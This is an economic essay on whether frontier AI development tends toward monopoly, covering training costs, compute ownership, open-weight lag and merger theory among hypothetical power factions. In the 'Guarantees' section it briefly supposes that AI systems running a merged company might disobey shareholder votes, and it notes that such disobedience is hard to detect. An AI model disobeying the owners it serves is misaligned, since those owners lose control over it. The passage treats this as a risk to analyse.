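When quality is cheap to improve, firms spend heavily to get ahead of one another, and only a few can afford to continue. More firms survive when improvements are expensive, because they give up the race sooner.

AI research gives a rough value for β. According to Goldstein and Salib, doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. If buyers valued a model in proportion to its performance, Sutton's equation would leave room for about five or six developers, however large the market became. But the last improvements may be worth far more than the earlier ones, for example if they let a company leave the model to work unattended. If doubling performance costs 1,000 times as much but makes the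 model ten times as valuable, there is room for only three developers.

### Network effects and lock-in

Some products become more useful as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. A social network with n users has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of friends, so doubling the users roughly quadruples the pairs. One firm can take over such a market even if its costs don't fall as it grows.

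In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur showed how chance can decide which product wins. Suppose customers arrive one at a time and choose between products X and Y. Half of them get a value of 10 from X and 8 from Y, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a product adds 0.2 to its value. At first, everyone buys the product they like better. But if X gets eleven customers ahead, its lead adds 2.2 to its relative value, enough to outweigh a preference of 2 for Y, and everyone who arrives after that buys X. One of the products is sure to get that far ahead eventually, on average after 121 customers.

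Arthur called this result lock-in. The winning product isn't necessarily the one that would have served people best in the long run. If X had 1,000 customers, a newcomer with none would have to be better by more than 200 to win the next one.

Lock-in is much weaker when people can use several products at once or switch together. Goldstein and Salib point out that MySpace collapsed soon after Facebook entered its market, and that TikTok, Pinterest and YouTube coexist with Facebook.

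### The case for concentration in AI models

An AI model has a large fixed cost for training, a smaller one for adapting it to each use, and a low cost for each answer. Korinek and Vipra stress that the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice. A developer can therefore spread the cost of training over many industries, so a natural monopoly in models would cover more of the economy than one in water or rail. If AI could do all cognitive work, the market for models would be practically the whole economy.

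Training has also become much more expensive. For 15 years, developers of the largest models multiplied the computing power they used by 4.1 a year and their spending on it by about 3 a year. Korinek and Vipra conclude that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer developers, but they add that the market is growing too and that nobody knows whether it will grow faster than training costs.

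In the Cournot example, the number of firms a market can support depends on how fast fixed costs grow relative to the number of customers. Suppose a market starts with nine firms, and fixed costs triple every year while the number of customers doubles. After three years there is room for four firms, and after five years for two. If the number of customers also tripled every year, there would still be room for nine.

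Korinek and Vipra compare the AI market with the early years of online platforms, when many firms lost money for years in the hope of becoming the monopolist, until the losses became unsustainable and only one or a few survived. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs already led to the takeovers of several smaller AI companies in 2024. A summary of their work, INET's *Neural Network Effects* (2024), adds that people used to one AI system may stay with it because learning another takes effort.

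Ordinary network effects are weak in this market because a ChatGPT user gains little when a stranger signs up. But a developer can train its next model on what its customers write. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the first company in a market gets recent and relevant data from real customers before anyone else. It can use this data to improve its answers, which attracts more customers and thus more data. Narechania and Sitaraman expect many fields to end up with only one or a few foundation models, the large general models that developers build applications on.

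Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that freely available models would prevent this, because the companies that use them still rent computers from a few large cloud providers. These providers can also compete with the developers of free software, as Amazon did in 2019 when it began to sell a database service based on the open-source program MongoDB. Licences can limit competition too. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed its permission.

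### The case against it

Goldstein and Salib reply that a company doesn't need the best model to compete for most customers. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a considerably better model, V3, for just over $5 million. That figure excludes the research behind V3, but other companies can now copy the method without repeating that research.

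There are two arguments that imitating leading AI models should stay cheap. First, better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of performance about every eight months, so a company that waits two years pays about an eighth as much. Second, each improvement requires far more computing than the one before, so a slightly worse model costs much less.

A short delay saves less than these examples suggest. Waiting four months cuts the cost by only 29 percent. If doubling performance takes 1,000 times as much computing, a model that performs 90 percent as well costs about 35 percent as much to train. A company that waits four months and also accepts the weaker model pays about a quarter of what the leader pays. Most newcomers still cannot afford that when the leader spends several billion dollars.

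Fast imitation also makes it harder to recover the cost of developing the leading model. If rivals catch up in four months, a developer that spent $8 billion has to earn back $2 billion a month. Goldstein and Salib, drawing on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, think that a short period of high profits followed by rapid imitation may be close to ideal, because it rewards innovation without letting anyone charge high prices for long. This is probably right for customers, but it doesn't ensure that several developers will stay at the frontier. One developer could build every new generation of models while the others imitated it.

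The two sides disagree most directly about data. Narechania and Sitaraman include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, among the methods that could give early leaders an advantage. Goldstein and Salib argue the opposite, that user data hardly matters because developers now improve models mainly by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, in virtual environments that engineers build. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people.

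Whether user data gives the leading firm an advantage depends on where the model practises. A company can generate mathematics problems without any customers, but it cannot easily simulate ten thousand factories. Goldstein and Salib concede that a model learning an electrician's job might have to watch and direct people at real sites, though the developer might then have to pay those people. RAND's model of two competing blocs includes this kind of learning from deployment, but nobody has measured how strong the effect is. Even if user data did matter, the leader's advantage could be temporary. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can catch up when each additional batch of data adds much less than the last.

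Customers may also want different things. One model might be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and many customers would pay for both. Some might also prefer one model's manner. These differences make undercutting less effective and leave each seller some profit to cover its fixed costs.

### How large the fixed costs really are

Goldstein and Salib argue that training costs are small relative to the market. They compare GPT-5's training cost, perhaps $1 billion, with the about $5 billion OpenAI spent answering users' questions and the more than $13 billion it earned in revenue in 2025. On these figures, the fixed cost is less than a tenth of revenue, which would leave room for many competitors.

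But the final training run is only a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of its research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. This implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, of which perhaps $8 billion went to research. That is eight times the figure Goldstein and Salib use, and it excludes salaries.

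After paying about $8 billion to serve its customers, OpenAI would have had only around $5 billion of revenue left to cover this research. Goldstein and Salib attribute AI companies' losses to investment in growth, and a single year of losses is normal in a young industry. But a developer that stopped this research would soon fall behind, so much of the cost will recur. Five developers with the same research budget would need combined gross profits of $40 billion a year. Until developers earn that much, investors and parent companies are paying for some of the competition, as they did in the early years of online platforms.

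### The leading models in 2026

So far, the number of strong competitors has grown. In September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of all other models. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models that surpassed the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, reached the top three in a popular ranking only 17 months after its founding. This is strong evidence against early lock-in, although xAI had exceptional access to money.

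The leaders were also close together in 2026. On Epoch AI's May capabilities index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. At the frontier's usual pace of about 14 points a year, the gap between first and last is less than four months of progress, and smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

Imitators with open-weight models still follow quickly, but they are no longer getting closer. No open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from early 2023, until July 2024, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o in about seven months. The average lag was four months in 2026, up slightly from about three in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

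The lag is longer for some skills. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, which include finding and exploiting security flaws. In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) had reported an estimate of four to seven months from Britain's AI Safety Institute. Open models trailed by about seven months in tests of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. A general index may therefore understate how long a customer with a particular need would wait for a free substitute.

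The lag also differs from the performance gap between open models and the best model on sale. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models using scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. In June the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4, which had been released only 3.4 months earlier. By then Claude Fable 5 had reached 60. Buyers who needed that extra performance could not get it from any open model, but those satisfied with GPT-5.4's performance no longer had to pay OpenAI for it.

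Revenue has been more concentrated than ability. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30 percent. Google was next with 7 percent. Counting OpenAI and Microsoft as one supplier gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 4,800, more than twice that of factions A to E. Goldstein and Salib cite a report in The Information that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion by March 2026 and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. Customers may have been slower to switch to better rivals out of habit, but they did switch.

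These figures fit Sutton's model better than they fit a natural monopoly or an open market. Revenue and spending have grown greatly, and about four or five companies still compete at the frontier.

### Who has the computing power

The computing power that leading AI developers use shows how expensive it has become to join them. Epoch AI estimates how much five of them used at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

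| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 10% |

These shares happen to be almost the same as those of factions A to E, and their Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 2,220. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind may well have used more computing power than OpenAI. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, used about 1.6 times as much as OpenAI had used a year earlier. A newcomer in 2026 therefore needed more computing power to rank fifth than it would have needed to match OpenAI at the end of 2024.

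The five use roughly two-fifths of the world's AI computing power, based on the January total in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI expects that the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production, and one developer's expansion would more directly reduce the computing power available to others.

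Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone held about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

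Some companies that rent out computing capacity compete with their customers. Google rents computers to Anthropic although both sell leading models, and SpaceX rents capacity to both of them. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use its control of OpenAI's computers to cripple OpenAI. So far the owners seem to have found it more profitable to rent to rivals than to refuse them, which helps keep several developers in business. An owner that expected to win the whole market might refuse.

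### From one market to the whole economy

A monopoly makes its owner dominant only if the owner can take a large part of what everyone else earns. The most a customer will pay for a product is the difference between what it earns with the product and what it would earn with the best alternative. Suppose a customer earns 100 a year, before paying for the model, by using a monopolist's AI model, and could earn 95 with a free model that is a few months older. The monopolist cannot charge more than 5 a year. If the customer could earn nothing without the monopolist's model, the limit would be 100.

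Even a monopolist usually captures less than the total gains its product could create, because it has to set one price for many customers. In the Cournot example, those gains are 50. A single seller charges 5 above unit cost and earns 25 before fixed costs, its customers keep 12.5, and the remaining 12.5 is lost because the higher price keeps some people from buying. A seller that knew exactly what each customer could afford might take nearly all 50. AI systems that can estimate what every customer earns would make this easier.

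Suppose one of five factions, A, holds 30 percent of all capital and sells something the other four cannot do without. Capital earns 30 percent a year, every faction reinvests all its income, and A takes a fixed share of what the others earn.

| Part of others' income that A takes | A's share after 1 year | After 10 years | Time until A holds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 32% | about 840 years |
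| 10% | 32% | 45% | about 83 years |
| 50% | 38% | 79% | about 16 years |

A monopolist that takes 1 percent of the economy would make little difference over any period worth planning for, whereas one that takes half would dominate within a couple of decades. ASML, which makes the machines used to produce chips, sells far too little to take even that 1 percent. But AI chips were a small part of the economy until recently, and a supplier can take much more when most production depends on what it sells.

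Models are probably the worst of the main inputs for extracting wealth. An owner with a lead of four to seven months can charge only for a newer model's advantage over an older one. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. An owner could extract much more if older models became useless against newer ones, for instance in financial trading or security, where a small advantage may decide who wins. It could also keep its best model to itself and earn money by competing with its former customers.

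Chips are harder to replace. Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips most developers use to train models, according to a February 2024 estimate cited by Korinek and Vipra. That figure excludes Google's own chip, the TPU, which isn't a GPU. TPUs provide about three-quarters of Google's computing power and nearly a fifth of the world's. Goldstein and Salib regard them as a serious challenge to Nvidia. AMD, Intel and Amazon are also trying to enter the market.

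Competition between chip designs does little to reduce dependence on companies further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips, and it relies on ASML's machines to make the most advanced ones. Neither TSMC nor ASML can take all the profit from AI, because ASML needs TSMC's orders about as much as TSMC needs ASML's machines. Monopolists whose products are useless without one another have to share what the final customer will pay, unless a single faction acquires them all.

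Energy seems a less likely source of monopoly. A local power grid is a textbook natural monopoly, but factions can generate their own electricity from gas, sunlight or nuclear fuel. Goldstein and Salib list power plants and airlines as industries that resemble natural monopolies but aren't. The AI chips in use at the start of 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, well under 1 percent of the world's electricity. If AI grew until it used most of the available energy, owning the best land and fuel would matter much more, though these also have many owners today.

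When companies at one stage of production compete hard, most of the gains go to their customers or to a monopolist elsewhere in the supply chain. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion but a profit margin of only 1 percent. Their combined profits would be $400 billion, less than a thousandth of world output.

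The scenario may overstate competition. It assumes that prices barely exceed the cost of running the models, which would leave each company about $100 billion a year to pay for research. That is only twice what OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. If research costs kept rising, four companies could not survive on such margins, so prices would have to rise or some companies would leave the market.

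The wealth a monopolist extracts also depends on how long rivals take to build a substitute. Railways lost much of their market power to lorries, and fixed telephone lines lost theirs to mobile phones, but both changes took decades. Rivals can copy an AI model in months, while a new chip factory takes years to build and no company has yet matched ASML's best machines. AI might shorten these delays by doing some of the engineering, unless the monopolist also controls the AI. In the table's last row, A would reach 79 percent of all capital if its rivals needed ten years to build a substitute, and 38 percent if they needed one year.

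## Whether one faction can buy out the others

A faction that sells something essential can slowly collect the other factions' income. It could also try to buy those factions outright, which would be faster and require no lead in technology. But even a rich faction can buy only from owners who agree to sell.

### Why combining can pay

Two competitors that merge can raise their prices, because they no longer compete with each other for customers. They can also share costs. If two AI developers each spend $8 billion a year on research, as OpenAI may have done in 2025, the merged company could drop one research programme and save up to $8 billion a year.

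A merger can also be profitable between companies that never competed. Suppose one company has a monopoly on AI chips and another on the AI services that run on them. The first unit of service would sell for 1 more than it costs to produce, and the price falls by 1 for every extra unit on the market. The chip maker earns the most by charging 0.50 above its own cost. The service company treats this markup as a cost and adds 0.25 of its own, so customers pay 0.75 above the true cost and buy 0.25 units. The chip maker earns 0.125 and the service company 0.0625, for a total of 0.1875.

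A merged company would supply its own chips at cost, sell 0.50 units at 0.50 above that cost, and earn 0.25. That is a third more than the two companies' combined profit, and customers would also pay less. Economists call the original problem double marginalisation, and *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* lists avoiding it as one advantage of very large firms.

Double mark-ups do more damage in longer chains, such as the one from ASML's machines through TSMC's factories to Nvidia's chips. With three monopolists in a row, total profit falls to about 0.11. If the last two merged, their joint profit would rise by a third, but the first firm's profit would double even though it took no part in the merger.

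Companies can avoid double mark-ups without merging. The chip maker could sell its chips at cost and charge a fixed annual fee. If AI agents make such contracts easier to write and monitor, factions will have less reason to merge for this purpose.

### Outbidding a newcomer

Suppose n firms sell the same service and each chooses its output as in the earlier Cournot example. Each firm then earns 1/(n + 1)² before fixed costs.

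| Firms | Profit of each | Total profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 1/9 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 1/25 | 0.160 |
| 5 | 1/36 | 0.139 |

A monopolist earns more than two competitors earn together. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery used this difference to explain why a monopolist may outbid a newcomer for a new technology. Suppose a laboratory sells a patent that would let a second firm into the market. The monopolist earns 1/4 alone, and each firm would earn 1/9 if the newcomer got the patent. The newcomer would therefore pay up to 1/9, or 4/36, for it. The monopolist would pay up to 1/4 − 1/9 = 5/36 to keep the newcomer out, so it can outbid the newcomer.

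The monopolist doesn't have to use what it buys. The textbook chapter *Entry* (Rasmusen, 1999) describes an American caviar company that announced in 1976 that it had developed synthetic caviar. The company would not sell it in the United States unless the Soviet Union introduced a synthetic caviar first.

A monopolist has this bidding advantage, but individual firms in an oligopoly, such as factions A to E, do not. If a third firm entered a market shared by two, each incumbent would lose 1/9 − 1/16 = 7/144, while the newcomer would gain 9/144. Neither incumbent would outbid the newcomer on its own, although their combined loss of 14/144 would exceed the newcomer's gain.

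The advantage also disappears if the new technology makes the old one worthless. Suppose the new technology would earn its owner 1 and leave the old monopolist with nothing. The monopolist and a challenger would then each pay up to 1 for it. If nobody else could get the technology, the monopolist would gain only 3/4 by introducing it, because it already earns 1/4. Economists call this the replacement effect. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006), a survey of research on competition and innovation, explains that this effect can give a secure monopolist less incentive to innovate than a competitive firm. So a dominant AI faction might neglect breakthroughs until a rival came close to making them.

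Stephen Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that Gilbert and Newbery's argument assumes nobody can resell a patent. If owners can resell, the firm better at research wins the patent race, and one firm then buys the other's patent. The market still ends up with a monopolist, but it could just as well be the newcomer as the incumbent.

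A dominant firm can also buy start-ups after they have invented something. Denicolò and Polo, in *Acquisitions, Innovation and the Entrenchment of Monopoly*, find that this encourages invention at first, since inventors hope to sell for a high price. Later it may discourage invention if each purchase makes the buyer harder to challenge. Bryan and Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust Limits on Startup Acquisitions*, model a leading firm that faces no antitrust law. It keeps buying start-ups until it has a monopoly, and then offers much less for them, because the purchases help it most while it still has a competitor that could use the inventions.

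### Why rivals hold out

Buying established rivals is harder than keeping out new ones. Suppose A, B and C share the market and each earns 1/16. If A and B merge, two firms remain and each earns 1/9. A and B together earned 1/8 before the merger, so merging reduces their joint profit by a ninth, while C's profit rises by 78 percent.

The merged firm loses because it cuts output to raise the price, and C produces more to take advantage of the increase. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds pointed out this result in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983). It had gone unnoticed in a model economists had used for well over a century. With five equal firms in the market, four would have to merge just to break even.

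A could try to avoid this loss by buying both B and C. But if B sells and C refuses, C will be one of two firms and earn 1/9. C will therefore not sell for less than 1/9, and by the same reasoning neither will B. After paying both of them, A keeps

1/4 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 1/36

which is less than the 1/16 it had at the start. If there were a fourth firm, A would have to pay out more than the entire monopoly profit.

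With only two firms, the purchase is profitable. A buys B for 1/9 and keeps 5/36, compared with the 4/36 it earned before. There is no third firm to benefit from the higher price, and if B refuses, both firms' profits stay the same.

*The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition* (Kamien and Zang, 1990) reaches a similar conclusion using a more general model of owners who bid for one another's firms. In the model, acquisitions can create a monopoly only in industries that start with relatively few firms. In other industries, buyers can achieve at most a limited partial monopoly, and a rule that nobody may acquire more than half of the firms can prevent even that.

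In *Mergers for Monopoly* (1984), Robert Mackay analyses the same problem for an industry of many small firms, with no antitrust law and no way for new firms to enter. A promoter who owns no firms always loses money, because every owner demands what they could earn by staying out of the merger and charging the higher price it creates. A promoter who already owns several firms may profit, because each purchase raises the value of those firms. Even then, the promoter gains less per firm than the owners who sell or stay out.

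Shareholders within a single target can also hold out. Suppose B has thousands of small shareholders, and its shares are worth 100 each now but would be worth 130 under A's management. A offers 115. A shareholder who expects the bid to succeed should refuse, because the share will soon be worth 130. If everyone reasons this way, the bid fails.

But a bidder can also exploit each shareholder's fear that the others will sell. In Rasmusen's example, shares in a company are worth 30. A bidder offers 10 for 51 percent of them and 5 for the rest, provided that shareholders tender at least 51 percent. Each shareholder does better by selling than by risking getting only 5, so the bidder gets the company for about a quarter of its value. A faction with a single owner can refuse such an offer.

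### Ways around a hold-out

One solution is for A to offer to buy B and C only if both accept. A refusal would then leave all three firms in the market, so each seller would give up 1/16 by selling, instead of 1/9. If A paid each of them just over 1/16, it would keep almost 1/8, nearly twice what it earned before.

If the deal requires unanimous agreement, B and C can each block it, so either could demand most of the extra 1/16 that the monopoly would earn. Mackay therefore doubts that this condition solves the problem, because it replaces one reason to hold out with another. Two sellers might settle for an equal split, leaving each of the three parties with 1/12, but two hundred sellers would probably never agree.

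A could instead buy the firms one at a time. It might offer B 1/16 and announce that it will abandon the plan if B refuses. If B believes this, it loses nothing by selling. A then pays C 1/9 and keeps 11/144, which is more than the 9/144 it started with. But B's price is little more than half of C's, so if B suspects that A would return with a better offer, it will wait.

A could reassure B by promising to pay it the difference if C gets a higher price. This removes the suspicion but also the saving, because A would again pay 1/9 to each. Such a clause works better in Mackay's industry of many firms, because it makes a second round of purchases too expensive, so owners can believe that the first round is the last.

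*Do Mergers Lead to Monopoly in the Long Run?*, by Gowrisankaran and Holmes, models how an industry changes over time without antitrust policy. Both monopolies and perfectly competitive industries stay as they are in the model. At intermediate levels of concentration, according to their *Mergers and the evolution of industry concentration*, the dominant firm may buy or sell capital, depending on how well it can commit to its future behaviour. The more owners value the future, the harder it is to monopolise the industry, because the dominant firm cannot promise not to raise prices later. AI factions that plan far ahead might therefore be harder to buy out than human owners who want their money soon.

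### When savings outweigh the loss

Large cost savings can remove the obstacle. Merging costs A and B 1/72 in profit, so it pays if it saves them a fixed cost of more than 1/72, about 22 percent of what each firm earned before fixed costs. If fixed costs exceed about 28 percent of those earnings, A can even afford to buy both B and C at the price they hold out for.

These thresholds are not high for AI developers. OpenAI's estimated research spending in 2025 exceeded the revenue it had left after paying to serve customers. If most of that research duplicates rivals' work, two developers could gain a great deal by merging, even though a third would also gain. But some of the duplication may be useful, because separate teams try different ideas, and a merged company that dropped one team would have fewer chances of a breakthrough.

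Lower running costs can also help make a merger profitable. If each unit costs 1 to produce and the first unit would sell for 2, merging A and B is profitable once it cuts the cost per unit by about 3 percent. A faction with much better AI could probably achieve that by running its rival's factories more efficiently. However, B could demand a higher price to get part of the saving, or could rent the better AI and stay independent.

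Whether a merger is profitable also depends on how firms compete. Martin Pesendorfer's *Mergers under entry* (2005) cites a result by Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson for firms that sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. In their model, a merger is profitable however many firms there are, because rivals respond to the merged firm's higher prices by raising their own. AI models differ in style and ability, so this model may describe the market better than Cournot's. The firms outside the merger still benefit from it, so they have the same reason to let someone else do the buying.

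### Newcomers after a purchase

A buyer that has acquired every rival may soon face new ones. Pesendorfer studies a market that one new firm enters in every period. If the only two firms merge, they gain 1/36 in the first period, because a monopoly earns 1/4 while two separate firms earn 2/9 together. After that, the merged firm is one of two firms, then one of three, and so on, while two separate firms would keep two shares of the market. Over all periods, the merged firm earns about 0.65, compared with 0.79 for the two separate firms together. Patient owners therefore refuse the merger that is profitable in the simple two-firm example.

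The incumbents could instead buy each newcomer as it arrives. Every incumbent benefits from this but would rather let another pay. Pesendorfer finds that patient firms can solve the problem by taking turns at random, because each knows that a refusal would end the arrangement and let the number of firms grow. The arrangement first becomes possible with six incumbents, and it then keeps their number at six. The industry stays a stable oligopoly with no single owner. Pesendorfer mentions the toy makers Mattel and Hasbro, which often bought new competitors immediately, as a possible example.

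Paying off newcomers also attracts more of them. In a numerical example from Rasmusen, a newcomer spends 300 on production capacity and would earn only 299 by competing, so it would stay away without the prospect of a buyout. But the incumbent earns so much more without a competitor that it pays 712 to buy the newcomer out. The incumbent's profit is then 412, compared with 999 if nobody could enter.

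Rasmusen adds that a large number of potential newcomers can make entry less attractive, because buying one of them does the incumbent little good when others are waiting. The incumbent would offer less, and no newcomer would want to enter first. In an economy of AI factions, a newcomer would also need capital. If one faction had bought nearly all of it, that would cut off the supply of newcomers in a way that monopolising a single industry does not.

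### What the sellers get

Buying a company changes who controls its assets, but it doesn't by itself make the buyer richer. Suppose again that A to E hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 percent of all capital. A cannot pay for the other 70 percent out of its own 30, and only the sellers could lend it the money. The owners of B, C, D and E would therefore end up with shares in A or A's promises to pay.

If A paid in shares at fair prices, its original owners would hold 30 percent of the only company left. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from 2,250 to 10,000 if measured by control but stay at 2,250 if measured by ownership. The buyout would concentrate wealth only if the sellers spent what they received, accepted too little, or never got paid.

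Non-payment is a serious risk when the buyer will be the only power left. E can rely on a court today because A is not strong enough to ignore it. Once A controls every factory, data centre and security force, it might cancel E's shares, dilute them, or raise the price of everything E could buy with its money. A faction that wants lasting influence has to weigh this risk before it sells.

If E thinks A has a one-in-two chance of keeping its word, E should ask for at least 20 percent of all capital in return for its own 10 percent. If the chance is one in ten, E should ask for all the capital, and if it is lower than that, no offer is enough. A cannot solve this by offering more, because a larger promise is worth little when A may not keep it, and it gives A more reason to break its word.

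The other sellers face the same problem. Suppose that combining all five factions would raise the total value of their capital from 100 to 110. A's own capital is worth 30, so A can promise the others at most 80 for their 70 without ending up worse off. They should accept only if they think A is at least 87.5 percent likely to pay. If combining doubled the total value, about 41 percent would be enough.

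These figures assume that a faction values influence in proportion to its size. An owner who mainly wants a comfortable life would sell for much less, since a family with a tenth of the world's capital could hardly spend a hundredth of it. Such an owner could also demand early payment and spend it while A still has rivals. A faction with plans for the distant future can't do that, because what it wants to buy doesn't exist yet.

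Independence is also worth less to a faction that is falling behind. In the earlier example of superexponential growth without trade, E's share falls from 10 percent to 3 percent. If E expects this, an offer of 5 percent is attractive as long as E sees more than a 60 percent chance that A will honor it. A growing technological lead therefore makes buyouts easier, and a leader has some reason to wait before making an offer.

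The order of sales also affects whether A pays. If E sells first, B, C and D can still insist that A pay, and they have reason to if they may want to sell later. Each further sale removes one of these enforcers. The last faction to sell can ask the highest price, but no other faction is left to make A pay it.

B also has to worry that if it helps A buy out D and E, A will target it next. Similarly, members of Forethought's winning bloc might fear that some of them would later outgrow the rest.

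### Guarantees

Forethought replies that members of a winning bloc might use AI to make binding commitments, or might share an ideology that gives them no reason to split. The same could apply to a buyout. In principle, all five factions could merge their goals by handing their assets to a jointly designed AI system that serves each of them in proportion to its shares. If every faction could inspect the system and confirm that it would keep to the agreement, no one would have to trust A.

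Ordinary shares with votes would give weaker protection. B, C, D and E would together have 70 percent of the votes and could replace A's managers, but only if the AI systems that run the company obeyed the vote. Current methods for checking whether an AI system will disobey when it can are too unreliable for any faction to stake its entire future on them.

E could keep something as security, such as its own power plants and chip factories, or a part of the company's defences that A cannot control. This might well make A's promise believable. But if E can punish A for breaking that promise, E still has some independent power, so A hasn't completely bought it out.

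A buyout with reliable guarantees could still create a singleton, but that singleton would have to serve five owners. Economic competition would then end in a unipolar world in which none of the original factions was dominant.

### The American merger wave

Mergers among American manufacturers between 1895 and 1904 were a large practical test of these theories. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 firms that disappeared into consolidations, many of which combined several competitors at once. Of the 93 consolidations whose market shares she could trace, 72 controlled at least 40 percent of their industry and 42 controlled at least 70 percent.

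Hold-outs did not prevent firms from buying most of an industry. High fixed costs probably explain part of this. Many firms had built expensive factories shortly before the depression of the 1890s and then fought ruinous price wars to keep them running. Promoters also often paid in shares of the new company, so sellers received part of the monopoly profit they helped create.

United States Steel was the largest of these companies. The banker J. P. Morgan organised it in 1901, and it began with about two-thirds of American steel production. Mackay quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who notes that the organisers paid far more for the steel firms than they seemed to be worth as going concerns. Many people thought this defrauded the new company's shareholders. But over the years the shareholders did about as well as those of other large firms, which suggests that the prices paid for the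 firms reflected monopoly profits the company went on to earn.

U.S. Steel lost market share. It kept prices high, which helped competitors such as Bethlehem Steel expand. By the mid-1920s it produced less than half of the country's steel, and by the late 1930s about a third. The three-firm example and Pesendorfer's model would predict this decline. The company's caution about antitrust law may also have contributed, and its plants were slower and less efficient than those of some rivals.

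The U.S. Steel case shows that buying an industry can be profitable without giving the buyer permanent control. It is weaker evidence about a faction that buys most of the economy, because U.S. Steel's competitors could get ore, machines, workers and loans from people it didn't control. An AI faction that owned most of the world's mines, robots and capital could deny its competitors all of these inputs.

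### AI deals in 2025 and 2026

Large technology companies have made many purchases in AI, but they have mostly bought suppliers, tools and skilled staff. The table lists some of the main deals.

| Deal | Value | Form and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI | $250 billion for xAI | Merger, February 2026 |
| Google and Wiz | $32 billion | Full purchase, completed March 2026 |
| Cohere and Aleph Alpha | reported $20 billion | Merger, agreed September 2026 |
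| Nvidia and Groq | about $20 billion | Licence and hiring, December 2025 |
| Meta and Scale AI | $14.3 billion | 49 percent stake and hiring, June 2025 |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face | $12.9 billion | Full purchase, announced 2026 |
| Google and Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Licence and hiring, July 2025 |

None of these deals combines two of the five developers that use the most computing power. *From energy to AI* (Sunil, 2026) includes SpaceX's merger with xAI among five major American deals of the year. That merger joined a rocket and satellite company to an AI developer, and Elon Musk already controlled both. Google's purchase of Wiz, a cloud security company, was its largest ever, according to *Big Tech AI Acquisitions Surge With Google's $32B Wiz Deal* (Blake, 2026). *The 10 Biggest Tech M&A Deals In 2026 (So Far)* (Whiting, 2026) lists that purchase and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face,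 which runs the best-known website for sharing open-weight models. Nvidia sells the chips on which many of those models run, so the deal resembles a merger between a chip maker and a service company more than one between two rivals.

The planned merger of Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha is the clearest example of two competing model developers combining (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Both are much smaller than the leading developers. They are more plausibly merging to share research costs than to raise prices, since customers could easily switch to a larger competitor. A merger between smaller companies can also help keep several competitors in the market if neither company would have survived alone.

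An attempt to buy one of the leading developers failed in February 2025. A group of investors led by Musk, whose company xAI already competed with OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit that controlled OpenAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer, saying OpenAI was not for sale. The price may have been too low, since investors valued the whole company at $500 billion eight months later. But the directors also had to protect the non-profit's mission, so a higher offer might not have changed their minds.

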